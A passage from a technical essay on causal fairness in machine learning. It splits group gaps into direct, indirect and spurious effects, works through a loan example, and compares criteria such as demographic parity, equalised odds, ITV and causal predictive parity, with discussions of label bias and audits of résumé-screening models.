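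The classifier's behaviour is the same under either definition of sex. After pairing, it rarely responded to changes in bodily features, responded more often to changes in hair length, and still had an equalised-odds gap of about 50 points. The definition determines whether the classifier counts as nearly counterfactually fair despite this gap, or as never having been close to fair. A researcher who doesn't want to choose a definition could make two edited versions of each photograph, one that changes only the face and one that also changes the hair, and report the flip rate for both.

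## Splitting a group gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

The blond-hair classifier's gap is partly an effect of sex if sex affects hair length; otherwise it comes only from an association with sex. A single gap can contain both an effect and a non-causal association, and *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) shows how to measure each part.

The paths between the protected attribute A and the decision Ŷ fall into three kinds. A direct path is a single arrow from A to Ŷ, as when a lender's formula includes religion. An indirect path follows arrows forward from A to Ŷ through other variables, called mediators. Every other path is spurious, including the one in the loan example that runs from religion back to region and then through app use to the decision.

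### The three effects

From here on, let M stand for the mediators (and no longer for the margin complement), and let M(1) be the values they would take if an intervention set A to 1. Ŷ(0, M(1)) is then the decision for someone whom the rule treats as a member of group 0, but whose mediators have the values they would have in group 1. The three effects are differences between rates of favourable decisions:

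DE(1→0) = P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 1)

IE(0→1) = P(Ŷ(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 1)

SE(0→1) = P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

In words:

- The direct effect, DE, is the change in group 1's approval rate if the rule treated its members as members of group 0 while their mediators stayed as they are.
- The indirect effect, IE, also concerns members of group 1 whom the rule treats as members of group 0. It is the change in their approval rate when their mediators move from the values they would have in group 0 to the values they have in group 1.
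- The spurious effect, SE, is the difference in approval rates that would remain between the two sets of people if everyone belonged to group 0.

These effects add up to the group gap:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = SE(0→1) + IE(0→1) − DE(1→0)

Suppose an employer hires 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. If it treated members of group 1 as members of group 0, it would hire 50% of them with their present qualifications. If they also had the qualifications they would have had in group 0, it would hire 40%. The direct effect is 50 − 60 = −10 points, the indirect effect is 50 − 40 = 10, and the spurious effect is 40 − 30 = 10. The gap is the indirect effect plus the spurious effect minus the direct effect, which is 10 + 10 − (−10) = 30 points.

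The direct effect has a minus sign because it measures a change from group 1 to group 0, while the gap measures the difference from group 0 to group 1. In linear models, reversing the direction only reverses the sign, so Zhang and Bareinboim can write the gap as a plain sum of three effects. They also give a version that measures the direct and indirect effects in group 0. When effects are not linear, the two versions can divide the same gap differently.

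The last two terms, IE(0→1) − DE(1→0), are together the effect of changing A while keeping the people the same. Counterfactual fairness makes this effect zero, so the entire gap of a counterfactually fair model is spurious, however large. The same holds for the bank whose customers were a selected group, although Zhang and Bareinboim consider only spurious paths that begin with an arrow into A.

A counterfactually fair model can have nonzero direct and indirect effects that cancel, as they do for the red-car insurer that predicts W − 2A. *Causal Fairness Analysis* describes a less benign case, in which women perform better at a company but a biased executive raises men's salaries by enough to offset the difference. Nobody's salary would change if their gender were different, so the salaries are counterfactually fair, yet women earn less than men who perform equally well.

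Opposite effects on different people can also average out to zero. In another example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a startup is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. The direct effect is zero across all applicants, but it is 3.6 points among the women, who tend to be younger. A nonzero part therefore shows that a path of that kind exists, but such a path can exist even when the part is zero.

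### The standard fairness model

To estimate the three parts, an analyst needs to know which variables lie on which paths. The standard fairness model in *Causal Fairness Analysis* reduces this task to sorting the variables into four blocks:

- the protected attribute, A
- the confounders, Z, which A does not affect
- the mediators, M, which A may affect
- the outcome or decision under study

Confounders may affect mediators, and both may affect the outcome. The analyst need not draw the arrows among the confounders or among the mediators, because they make no difference to the three effects.

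The model assumes that no hidden variable links the blocks, although A and the confounders may be associated with each other. People of different groups who have the same confounders are then comparable. This makes it possible to estimate the spurious effect from ordinary data:

SE(0→1) = Σ_z P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Z = z) × [P(Z = z | A = 1) − P(Z = z | A = 0)]

The formula takes group 0's approval rate at each value of the confounders and calculates how the overall rate would change if group 0 had group 1's mix of confounders. It works only if group 0 has members at every confounder value that occurs in group 1. Similar formulas give the direct effect, by comparing the groups at the same confounders and mediators, and the indirect effect, by comparing their mediators at the same confounders.

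These assumptions are enough to estimate effects for whole groups or for people with the same confounder values. They are generally not enough to estimate the effect for people with particular mediator values, which the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness requires. An auditor may therefore be able to measure the spurious part of a gap but not determine whether the model is counterfactually fair.

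If hidden variables may link the blocks, the data usually give only a range of possible values for each effect. Rho and colleagues allowed for such variables in their COMPAS audit. With age as the protected attribute, the interval for the spurious effect ran from −26 to +32 percentage points, so they could not determine its direction.

### The loan example

In the loan example, religion affects neither app use nor the lender's decision, so the direct and indirect effects are zero. Region is the confounder. The lender approves 70% of group 0 applicants from region 1 and 30% of those from region 0, so

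SE(0→1) = 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24

The whole gap of 24 points is spurious. An analyst who does not know the graph could reach a different answer from the same decisions, depending on what the data include and on where app use goes:

| Recorded besides religion | App use treated as | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App use | Mediator | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
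| App use | Confounder | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| App use and region | Mediator | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The answer depends on which block the analyst puts app use in, unless the analysis includes region. Including region gives the right answer even when app use is in the wrong block.

The gap in repayment can be split the same way. Both groups repay at 70%, and religion does not affect repayment, so all three parts are zero. The 24-point spurious effect on decisions therefore has no matching effect on repayment, and a criterion called causal predictive parity would detect this mismatch.

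The split is harder to estimate for repayment than for decisions, because the lender's rule uses only the app, while hidden carefulness affects both app use and repayment. Suppose the analyst records only religion and app use, and treats app use as a confounder. Among people with the same app use, members of group 1 repay about 4 points less often than members of group 0. The formulas would therefore give a direct effect of religion of about −4 points and a spurious effect of about +4 points. Both estimates would be wrong, although they sum to the correct gap of zero. Recording region would correct this error too.

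### Is a spurious effect discrimination?

*Causal Fairness Analysis* links both indirect and spurious paths to disparate impact, the legal doctrine on neutral practices that harm a protected group, and adds that business necessity may justify using some of the variables involved. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) overstates this position when it calls the spurious effect "legally admissible" and attributes that view to *Causal Fairness Analysis*.

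The argument for permitting spurious effects is that group membership does not cause them, so changing an applicant's group would not change the decision. The common cause may also be a sound reason for the decision. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires only highly educated applicants in a society where education makes people less religious. The company therefore hires non-believers and turns believers away, and it tells a court that education explains the gap.

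In a simulation of this case with 5,000 applicants, the gap was 100 percentage points and entirely spurious. Older causal measures were close to zero. The total effect of religion, for example, was 1.4 percentage points. The court's expert would therefore find no effect of religion on hiring despite the gap.

Zhang and Bareinboim nevertheless classify spurious paths as a form of indirect discrimination. Their main reason is redlining, where a bank refuses to serve certain areas and so excludes the racial groups that live there, without needing to consider anyone's race. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018), they apply the same three-part split to equalised odds and object that counterfactual fairness covers only causal paths. The loan example supports this objection, since its equalised-odds gap is also 24 points and entirely spurious.

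Rho and colleagues distinguish real-world outcomes from an algorithm's scores. If Black defendants reoffended more often only because of where they lived, one might say that this spurious effect on reoffending was not unfair, since race did not cause it. But an algorithm that receives or infers a defendant's postcode can use it against Black defendants. Rho and colleagues would therefore count a spurious effect on a risk score as unfair, especially when nobody knows all the variables on the path. Of the measures they tested on COMPAS, only the spurious effect showed a racial bias.

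There is also a legal argument against exempting spurious effects. Zhang and Bareinboim note that US plaintiffs must show a strong causal connection between the practice and the disparity. The lender's rule causes the whole gap in approvals, even though religion causes none of it.

A gap can therefore be entirely spurious whether or not it is acceptable. Both the hiring and lending gaps are entirely spurious, but the company can defend its use of education if the job requires it, whereas the lender has no comparable defence for a payment app that does not affect repayment.

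A rule that exempted all spurious effects would also make liability depend on how an analyst classifies the variables. *Causal Fairness Analysis* lists postcodes among possible confounders, but a postcode is a mediator if segregation makes race affect where people live. It also treats a defendant's prior offences as a mediator between race and the COMPAS score, whereas the graph of Rho and colleagues has no arrow from race to prior offences. A gap through prior offences would therefore be indirect in one analysis and spurious in the other.

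FairPFN is a correction method that leaves out spurious effects. It is a neural network that takes a table of data with the protected attribute marked and predicts what the outcomes would be without that attribute's influence. The user does not need to supply a causal graph. Robertson and colleagues trained it on about 1.5 million artificial causal models. For each one, they generated outcomes twice, once normally and once after cutting every arrow that leaves the protected attribute, and trained the network to predict the second set.

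In all of these models the protected attribute has no causes, so there is no spurious effect through a common cause for the network to learn. In the loan example, religion has no outgoing arrows, so removing such arrows would change nothing. The target would still be repayment, and a lender that predicted repayment from the app and used a cut-off of 0.70 would still have a gap of 24 points.

The network might shrink that gap anyway, because in its training data an association between religion and app use would normally mean that one affected the other, with religion as the cause. It would then be correcting for an effect that does not exist. Robertson and colleagues say that future versions should relax the assumption that protected attributes have no causes.

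### Auditing models that screen résumés

The most detailed recent application of the split is to hiring. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, March 2026) provides 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations. Their gender, race, age, state and education come from a US population survey, and their years of experience and names come from other national data. Earlier audits often changed only the name or stated gender on a résumé, which breaks the usual links between a person's group, education and experience.

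Yu and colleagues divide the indirect effect into two parts. One runs through education and experience, which an employer might defend as relevant to the job, and the other through names and addresses, which are proxies for group membership. These two sets of mediators may affect each other, so the size of each part depends on which set the analyst changes first. Yu and colleagues therefore average the results over both orders.

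They tested four language models on text résumés, and four models that also process images on pictures of résumés with and without a profile photo. Each model scored how well the applicant suited the job, from 0 to 100. With five occupations, three résumé formats, two protected attributes (gender and race) and four models for each format, there were 120 cases. They counted an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The main patterns were:

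| Pattern | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Direct effect, although the résumé does not state gender or race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel | 6 of 120 |
| Effect only through education and experience | 6 of 120 |
| Effect only through name and address | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both sets of mediators | 53 of 120 |

The 53 cases with effects through both sets of mediators are the best argument for dividing the indirect effect. In these cases, a single number would combine an effect that an employer might defend with one that it probably could not.

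The 49 direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer gender or race from names and other details. But a model that infers gender from a name is responding to the name, which is a mediator, so that response is part of the indirect effect. To keep the estimates stable, the researchers merged categories in variables that had many. If they merged first names this way, the names within a group could still differ between men and women, and the estimate would count the models' response to that difference as direct.

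Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. This result is easier to explain, because a photo gives the model information about gender and race that is not among the recorded mediators. But Yu and colleagues warn that their image generator may also have varied hairstyles and glasses, so some of the increase could come from hair rather than the face. The experiments on blond hair have the same ambiguity.

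The audit has not been tried on a model with a known bias, so it is unclear how accurately it estimates the size of each effect. The audited models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were also older or smaller than the best ones available in 2026.

*PopResume* estimates the total effect and its direct and indirect parts, adjusting for confounders such as age, but it does not measure spurious effects. If the men who apply for a job are older than the women, and a model prefers older applicants, men will score higher on average, but none of the reported effects will include this difference. Yu and colleagues treat a total effect of zero as equivalent to passing a test that compares outcomes between groups, but the two are equivalent only when there is no spurious effect.

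For each model and occupation, an auditor could calculate the missing part from the same data by subtracting the total effect from the difference in average scores.

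## Criteria that tie the permitted gap to the outcome

Knowing how large a gap is, and which paths produce it, does not settle how large it may be. Demographic parity gives the strictest answer, which is that there may be no gap at all:

|E(Ŷ | A = 1) − E(Ŷ | A = 0)| = 0

An auditor can check demographic parity without any record of outcomes. But if the groups' outcomes differ, demographic parity rules out even a model that never makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of the other would repay a loan. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would have a 10-point gap in approval rates. To close it, the lender would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would default.

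Other criteria allow a gap but use the outcome to limit its size.

### No wider than the outcome gap

The simplest limit requires introduced total variation (ITV), the size of the group gap minus the size of the outcome gap, to be zero or less:

|E(Ŷ | A = 1) − E(Ŷ | A = 0)| ≤ |E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0)|

The lender with perfect foresight passes, because both sides equal 10 points.

Equalised odds guarantees this limit when the outcome is yes or no and predictions lie between 0 and 1. The proof by Ashurst and colleagues is short. Let p₁ and p₀ be the outcome rates in the two groups. Under equalised odds, people with the same outcome have the same average prediction in both groups. Call this average m₁ for people with Y = 1 and m₀ for people with Y = 0. The average prediction in group a is then

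E(Ŷ | A = a) = pₐ·m₁ + (1 − pₐ)·m₀ = m₀ + pₐ·(m₁ − m₀)

Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

E(Ŷ | A = 1) − E(Ŷ | A = 0) = (p₁ − p₀)·(m₁ − m₀)

Since m₁ and m₀ both lie between 0 and 1, their difference is at most 1 in size, so the group gap cannot exceed the outcome gap. If a lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default, regardless of group, a 10-point gap in repayment between groups produces a 5-point gap in approvals.

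The same proof works with Y and Ŷ swapped. Suppose decisions are yes or no and meet the weaker form of calibration, which means that approved people repay at the same rate in both groups, as do refused people. The outcome gap then equals the group gap multiplied by the difference in repayment rates between approved and refused people, so the group gap is at least as wide as the outcome gap, which is a less welcome result. At the bank with a selected group of customers, approved customers repay at 78% and the others at 62%, so the 25-point gap in approvals goes with an outcome gap of 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04.

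The guarantee from equalised odds fails when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose half of group 1 would repay a whole loan and half would repay nothing, while everyone in group 0 would repay exactly half. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly and approved everyone who would repay at least half would approve 50% of group 1 and 100% of group 0. Equalised odds holds because the decision depends only on repayment, but the approval rates differ by 50 percentage points even though average repayment is 50% in both groups.

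Ashurst and colleagues have a version of the result that covers such cases. It uses mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one variable from another. Under equalised odds, we can learn no more about people's group from predictions than from outcomes. In this example, the amount a person repays identifies their group with certainty, while the lender's decision gives only partial information about it.

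### No stronger than the attribute's effect on the outcome

Beigang (2020) argues in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* that counterfactual fairness forbids too much. In the paper's example, a government department decides who gets a driving licence by predicting people's accident rates from their measured driving ability. A severe visual impairment reduces driving ability, and it is a protected attribute because it is a disability. The prediction for an impaired person would therefore have been different without the impairment, which violates counterfactual fairness, even though it seems fair to take account of how well people drive.

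To explain why, Beigang draws on the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, who defines discrimination as treating someone worse because of a perceived difference. Eidelson holds that discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect the person. One form of disrespect is denying that the person has the same moral worth as others. Beigang sets this form aside because it is unclear what it would mean for an automated system to do this. The other form is failing to treat the person as an individual, which includes giving too little weight to available, relevant evidence of how they have chosen to live.

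Beigang gives the example of a landlord who assumes that people of a certain religion do not pay their rent. An applicant of that religion has a secure job and good references from earlier landlords, but the landlord ignores both. The landlord gives religion more weight than its relevance to paying rent justifies, and gives too little weight to the applicant's job and references.

From this Beigang concludes that a protected attribute may influence a prediction only as far as it is relevant to the outcome. For a person in group a with inputs x, and with a′ as the other group, the attribute's effects on the prediction and on the outcome are

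α(Ŷ) = P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) − P(Ŷ(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

α(Y) = P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) − P(Y(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Causal relevance fairness requires that, for every such person,

|α(Ŷ)| ≤ |α(Y)|

Beigang states the condition without the absolute values, but the examples only make sense with them. In one example, a learning disability slightly lowers a student's performance, but the model predicts that the student will do terribly. If the disability lowers the chance of passing by 5 percentage points and the predicted chance by 40, the condition without absolute values is −0.40 ≤ −0.05. This is satisfied, even though Beigang calls the prediction wrongful.

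In the driving case, the criterion works for predicted risks but not for licensing decisions. Suppose a severe impairment raises someone's risk of an accident from 10% to 40%. A predicted risk that rises by the same amount meets the criterion. But if the department refuses a licence to everyone with a risk above 30%, the impairment raises the chance of refusal by 100 percentage points and the chance of an accident by only 30. Applied to decisions, the criterion would rule out the refusal that Beigang wants to permit, so a cut-off needs a separate rule.

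I also think the argument from treating people as individuals supports more than the formula captures. A lender that refuses careful applicants because they lack an app, when it could have asked for their payment records, gives too little weight to evidence of how they have handled money. The landlord makes the same mistake with religion. The formula doesn't capture the lender's mistake because it covers only the influence of the protected attribute.

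### Limits for each path

A comparison of totals can hide what happens on a particular path. In the example of a model that imitates biased reviewers of CVs, ITV is negative, but the model has started to penalise degrees in statistics. To detect this, Ashurst and colleagues compare effects path by path. A path-specific effect is the change in a variable's average when A switches from 0 to 1 along a chosen set of paths P and keeps its original value everywhere else. The path-specific introduced effect is

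|effect of A on Ŷ along P| − |effect of A on Y along P|

In the CV example, the effect through the degree is zero in the reviewers' scores. Men are 60 percentage points more likely to have a maths degree, and the model adds 1.2 points for that degree, so the effect in the model's scores is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. The introduced effect is therefore +0.72, although the total is −1.28.

The 0.72 comes from the reviewers' direct preference for men. Gender is not an input to the model, so the model attributes part of that preference to the degree that most men have. An auditor who approved the degree as a relevant qualification would approve this effect too. Ashurst and colleagues warn that correction methods which block only the "unfair" paths risk moving the effect onto the "fair" ones in the same way. Their measure usually requires the causal graph, and sometimes the exact equations, whereas anyone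 can calculate ITV from a table of averages.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose a rule for the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap. It depends on business necessity, the legal ground on which a company may defend a practice that produces a group gap because it is relevant to the job or business. Let C stand for any one of the three parts. Then

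- C(Ŷ) = 0 if business necessity does not cover that kind of path
- C(Ŷ) = C(Y) if it does

The second condition, causal predictive parity, requires a permitted path to produce the same difference in predictions as in outcomes. Earlier work on path-specific fairness left permitted paths unrestricted, so a model could exaggerate a legitimate difference without breaking any rule.

Plečko and Bareinboim also use the rule to explain a well-known conflict between demographic parity and predictive parity, the weaker form of calibration. Both can hold only in degenerate cases where outcomes do not differ between the groups. The rule leads to demographic parity if business necessity covers no path, and to predictive parity if it covers every path. Partial coverage gives intermediate criteria. A developer therefore has to decide which paths are legitimate instead of choosing one of the two parities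 as the definition of fairness.

They illustrate the rule with COMPAS and an imagined court ruling. The court allows differences that arise because non-White and White defendants differ in age and sex, which are spurious effects, but not direct effects of race or indirect effects through criminal record and current charge. In percentage points, the parts contribute to the gap as follows, with a positive number meaning a higher rate for non-White defendants:

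| Part of the gap | In reoffending | In COMPAS predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 |
| Indirect | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Spurious | 3.2 | 3.8 |

COMPAS fails because the direct and indirect parts of the gap in its predictions should be zero and clearly are not. The spurious part should match the spurious part of the gap in reoffending, and the difference between the two is not statistically significant.

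Rho and colleagues used a different graph and attributed the whole racial gap in COMPAS to spurious paths. COMPAS can therefore violate the court's ruling under one graph and comply with its ban on direct and indirect effects under another. *Causal Humility* (2026) argues that causal methods can answer more questions about fairness than statistical ones, but their answers depend more heavily on a valid causal model.

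In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim add the missing rule for cut-offs. Both versions of their rule require the score to carry the same effect as the outcome along a permitted path. The cut-off may not add to that effect under weak business necessity, but it may add any amount under strong business necessity. In their hiring example, both versions accept scores of 0.49 for women and 0.51 for men if gender differences fall under business necessity, but only the strong version accepts the cut-off of 0.50, which rejects every woman. The driving department would also need the strong version. In another imagined COMPAS case, the court allows indirect and spurious effects but does not specify whether a cut-off may enlarge them, so the parties have to return for another hearing.

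### Verdicts on the loan example

The lender in the loan example approves 62% of group 1 and 38% of group 0, although both repay at 70%. Religion affects neither app use nor repayment. The criteria give the following verdicts:

| Criterion | Found in the lender's decisions | Allowed | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Group gap of 24 points | 0 | Fails |
| Equalised odds | Gap of 24 points among people with the same outcome | 0 | Fails |
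| ITV at or below zero | Group gap of 24 points | 0 (the outcome gap) | Fails |
| Limit on spurious effects | Spurious effect of 24 points | 0 | Fails |
| Counterfactual fairness | No effect of religion | 0 | Passes |
| Causal relevance fairness | No effect of religion | 0 (its effect on repayment) | Passes |
| Path-specific introduced effects, along arrows from A | No effect along any path | 0 | Passes |

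The verdicts are the same for the lender's scores, where the figure is 3.8 points instead of 24. Business necessity does not justify the lender's scores either. The spurious effect on repayment is zero, so Plečko and Bareinboim's rule requires a spurious effect of zero whether or not a court accepts the path as a business necessity. Even strong business necessity does not help, because the scores already have a spurious effect before anyone applies a cut-off.

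The criteria that the lender passes all limit the effect of religion on the decision. Religion has no effect here, so the lender passes however wide the gap becomes. Causal relevance fairness in particular cannot rule out a classifier that counterfactual fairness allows, because an effect of zero never exceeds another effect. Beigang describes a bank that predicts whether people will repay, where ethnicity affects neither the prediction nor repayment, as a standard case of fair prediction. The lender fits that description exactly, with religion in place of ethnicity.

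Path-specific introduced effects also miss this gap when an auditor considers only arrows that lead away from A. Ashurst and colleagues prove that a graph allows every optimal predictor to have a positive introduced effect if and only if one of the chosen paths runs forward from A, through a useful input, to the prediction. App use is useful to the lender, but no arrow leads to it from religion, so no such path runs through it.

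When repayment rates are equal, the criteria that reject the lender look more alike than they are. Suppose people from region 1 repay 10 percentage points more often than people from region 0, perhaps because region 1 has more jobs. The share of people from region 1 differs by 60 points between the groups, so the outcome gap is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. Demographic parity still allows no gap. The limit on ITV allows a gap of up to 6 points in either direction, and causal predictive parity requires a gap of exactly 6 points in favour of group 1 if business necessity covers regional differences. A 24-point gap fails all three criteria, but reducing it to 6 points would satisfy the last two.

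### Equal totals with different sources

The limit on ITV compares only the sizes of two averages, so a model can meet it even when the two gaps have different causes. Suppose religion affected which jobs people hold, and that group 1 therefore repaid at 82% and group 0 at 58%. The lender ignores jobs and still approves everyone who has the app. The outcome gap and the group gap are now both 24 points, so ITV is zero, even though the repayment gap comes entirely from jobs and the approval gap entirely from region. A secure job does not help a member of group 0 get approved, and coming from the wrong region still counts against them.

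Causal predictive parity would detect the mismatch if business necessity covered both indirect and spurious paths. The indirect effect is 24 points on repayment and zero on approvals, and the spurious effect is the reverse. The lender would also fail equalised odds. By the formula in the proof above, equalised odds allows a group gap as wide as the outcome gap only if m₁ − m₀ has size 1, and a lender that uses only the app is much less accurate than that.

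ITV also discards direction because it uses absolute values. If group 1 repays 10 percentage points more often but the lender approves group 0 10 percentage points more often, ITV is again zero. Causal relevance fairness and path-specific introduced effects share this weakness, but causal predictive parity avoids it by requiring equality.

Effects can also cancel within a single kind of path. If group 1 gained 10 points because of region and lost 10 because of age, the total spurious effect would be zero. An auditor who records both variables should therefore calculate their contributions separately.

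### When the recorded outcome is biased

A limit that refers to the outcome is reliable only if the outcome is recorded accurately. In the original loan example, both groups repay at 70%. If staff recorded 24 of every 100 people in group 0 as defaulters although they had repaid, recorded repayment would be 70% in group 1 and 46% in group 0. The lender's 24-point gap in approvals would then have an ITV of zero, although only the records had changed. Because religion would affect the recorded outcome, causal relevance fairness would also allow the lender's predictions to depend on religion.

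Criminal justice may be such a case. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. Some researchers defend the racial gap in COMPAS scores on the grounds that Black defendants are more likely to have prior arrests, which help predict reoffending. But if police arrest Black people more readily, the same bias affects both the prior arrests and the later arrests used as the outcome. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai therefore reject the argument that fairness reduces accuracy when accuracy is measured by how well the scores predict rearrest.

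How much effect of ethnicity on the prediction Beigang's criterion permits depends on which outcome an auditor chooses. Beigang takes ethnicity to have no effect on reoffending, so the criterion permits no effect on the prediction when reoffending is the outcome. If the outcome is rearrest and police practices differ by ethnicity, the criterion permits some effect.

Bias in the recorded labels can also make a growing gap appear to shrink. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a model trained on deliberately corrupted labels to mark out regions of face photographs. When the researchers raised the corruption level from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against the correct ones. The researchers call this the "biased ruler effect" and warn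 that closing the measured gap could widen the true one.

Giving a model the protected attribute does not correct errors in the recorded outcomes it learns from. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts diabetes from age, race and body mass index. It learned from doctors' diagnoses, but many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, and some groups see doctors less often. Compared with a standard that also counted blood tests, the model's scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

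Demographic parity avoids the problem because it does not use the outcome. In a simulated lending example with biased records, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that enforcing demographic parity removed every group disparity, while constraints that relied on the recorded outcome failed. Demographic parity succeeded partly because the simulated bias shifted every record in the disadvantaged group by the same amount, but the failure of the other constraints did not depend on the form of the bias.

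This difference underlies Wachter and colleagues' distinction between bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures, which *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) adopts. Bias-preserving measures use past outcomes as the baseline and require equal error rates against them. Bias-transforming measures, such as demographic parity, compare decision rates, so people must decide explicitly which differences to accept. Equalised odds is bias-preserving, and I would put the limit on ITV and causal predictive parity in the same category.

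*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) argues that when past decisions were unfair, a model should aim for the decision each person deserved, not the one they received. An auditor could then permit a gap between groups no larger than the gap in deserved decisions. But nobody has a record of what people deserved, so the auditor would have to rely on assumptions about it instead of the biased record of past decisions.

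Another response is to drop inputs that mainly help to predict the bias. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that a developer should exclude an input if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the recorded and the true outcome have opposite signs. In the paper's example, two people have the same criminal record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. The first has probably committed fewer crimes, because the police there catch a larger share of crimes, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests would therefore use neighbourhood to raise the score of the lower-risk person.

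This test requires some knowledge of the true outcome, but it doesn't require measuring that outcome for everyone. The test would not exclude the payment app in the loan example, where the record is accurate and the app predicts actual repayment.

### Tuning a predictor to meet both kinds of parity

Causal predictive parity compares two values of the protected attribute at a time. This works for religion recorded as two groups but not for age, because an auditor would have to compare every age with every other. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) replaces these comparisons with derivatives, which measure how fast one variable changes as another changes.

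Let A be age, and let M be an input that the developer may use, such as the number of prior offences. Edström and colleagues sort the paths in the causal graph into banned and permitted ones and set a condition for each kind:

- Along a banned path, the product of the derivatives must be zero. For A → Ŷ, this means ∂Ŷ/∂A = 0, so that the prediction does not respond directly to age.
- Along a permitted path, the derivatives must match those of the outcome. For M → Ŷ, this means ∂Ŷ/∂M = ∂E(Y | causes of Y)/∂M, so that one more prior offence changes the prediction as much as it changes the expected outcome.

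They prove that a predictor can meet both conditions if and only if

∂²E(Y | causes of Y) / ∂M∂A = 0

The effect of a prior offence on the outcome must be the same at every age. If it is larger for younger people, a predictor that does not respond to age cannot match the outcome at every age, because it has to give a prior offence the same weight for everyone. If the effect is the same at every age, the expected outcome is the sum of a term without age (A) and a term without prior offences (M). The developer can then fix age at some constant value in the second term.

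Edström and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. When it fails for the outcome, it may still hold for an earlier variable on an indirect banned path. The developer can then replace that variable with a version that A does not influence and predict from the replacement.

When no such predictor exists, their method looks for a compromise. It first trains a neural network without any fairness constraint and then adjusts the network to minimise

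distance from the original predictions

\+ λ₁ × size of the derivatives along banned paths

\+ λ₂ × change in the derivatives along permitted paths

The developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. A larger λ₁ gives priority to removing the banned influence, and a larger λ₂ to preserving the permitted one.

In one simulation, the outcome was −A + M + Z plus noise, where Z is another permitted input that is correlated with A. The effect of M did not depend on A, and the method came close to meeting both conditions. Penalising only the banned influence of A reduced the weights on M and Z from about 1 to about 0.5, because the network used these two permitted inputs to recover part of the negative effect of A. This is the same transfer that penalised statistics degrees in the CV example, and it is why the third term is necessary.

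In a second simulation, the outcome was A × M × Z plus noise. The effect of M is then A × Z. Because this effect depends on A, no predictor can meet both conditions. As expected, stronger weights reduced the banned influence but no longer brought the permitted influence closer to its true value.

Edström and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS data. They banned direct effects of race, sex and age on predicted reoffending and permitted paths through prior offences and the current charge. All the constrained networks were less accurate than the unconstrained one, and most were about as accurate as each other. The network with large values of both λ₁ and λ₂ preserved the permitted influences much better than the others, but its banned influence was slightly larger. Its standard was still recorded reoffending, so it would reproduce any bias in arrests that reaches the outcome through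 prior offences.

The method addresses only gaps that A causes. Edström and colleagues prove that removing A's influence along every path of forward arrows makes the direct and indirect effects zero, but their result does not cover the spurious effect. In the loan example, no such path runs from religion to the decision, so the second term is zero from the start. For a yes-or-no input such as app use, Edström and colleagues recommend comparing its two values instead of taking a derivative. If the lender listed app use as a permitted input, the third term would then penalise any change in the model's weight on it, which would help preserve the 24-point gap.

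## What happens to the gap when the model is corrected

The lender in the loan example could try to correct its model in several ways. It could drop the payment app, add the applicant's religion as an input, average the resulting scores over both religions, or add region. The table shows the effect of each correction, with approval for anyone who scores at least 0.70:

| Model | Score with the app | Score without it | Gap in average scores | Scores counterfactually fair? | Gap in approvals |
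| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App only (original) | 0.780 | 0.620 | 0.038 | Yes | 24 points |
| No inputs | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| App and religion | 0.765 in group 1, 0.805 in group 0 | 0.595 in group 1, 0.635 in group 0 | 0 | No | 24 points |
| App, averaged over religion | 0.785 | 0.615 | 0.041 | Yes | 24 points |
| App and region | 0.757 in region 1, 0.833 in region 0 | 0.567 in region 1, 0.643 in region 0 | 0 | Yes | 24 points |

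Three of the four corrections change the scores without changing a single loan.

### Dropping the app

Without the app, the lender can only assign every applicant the overall repayment rate of 0.70. The gap disappears, but the lender can no longer tell good risks from bad ones and loses its profit of 0.40 per applicant.

A milder correction keeps the app in the model but reduces its influence, as distillation did with hair length in the face classifiers. Halving that influence gives scores of 0.74 and 0.66 and a score gap of 0.019, but a cut-off of 0.70 still approves the same people.

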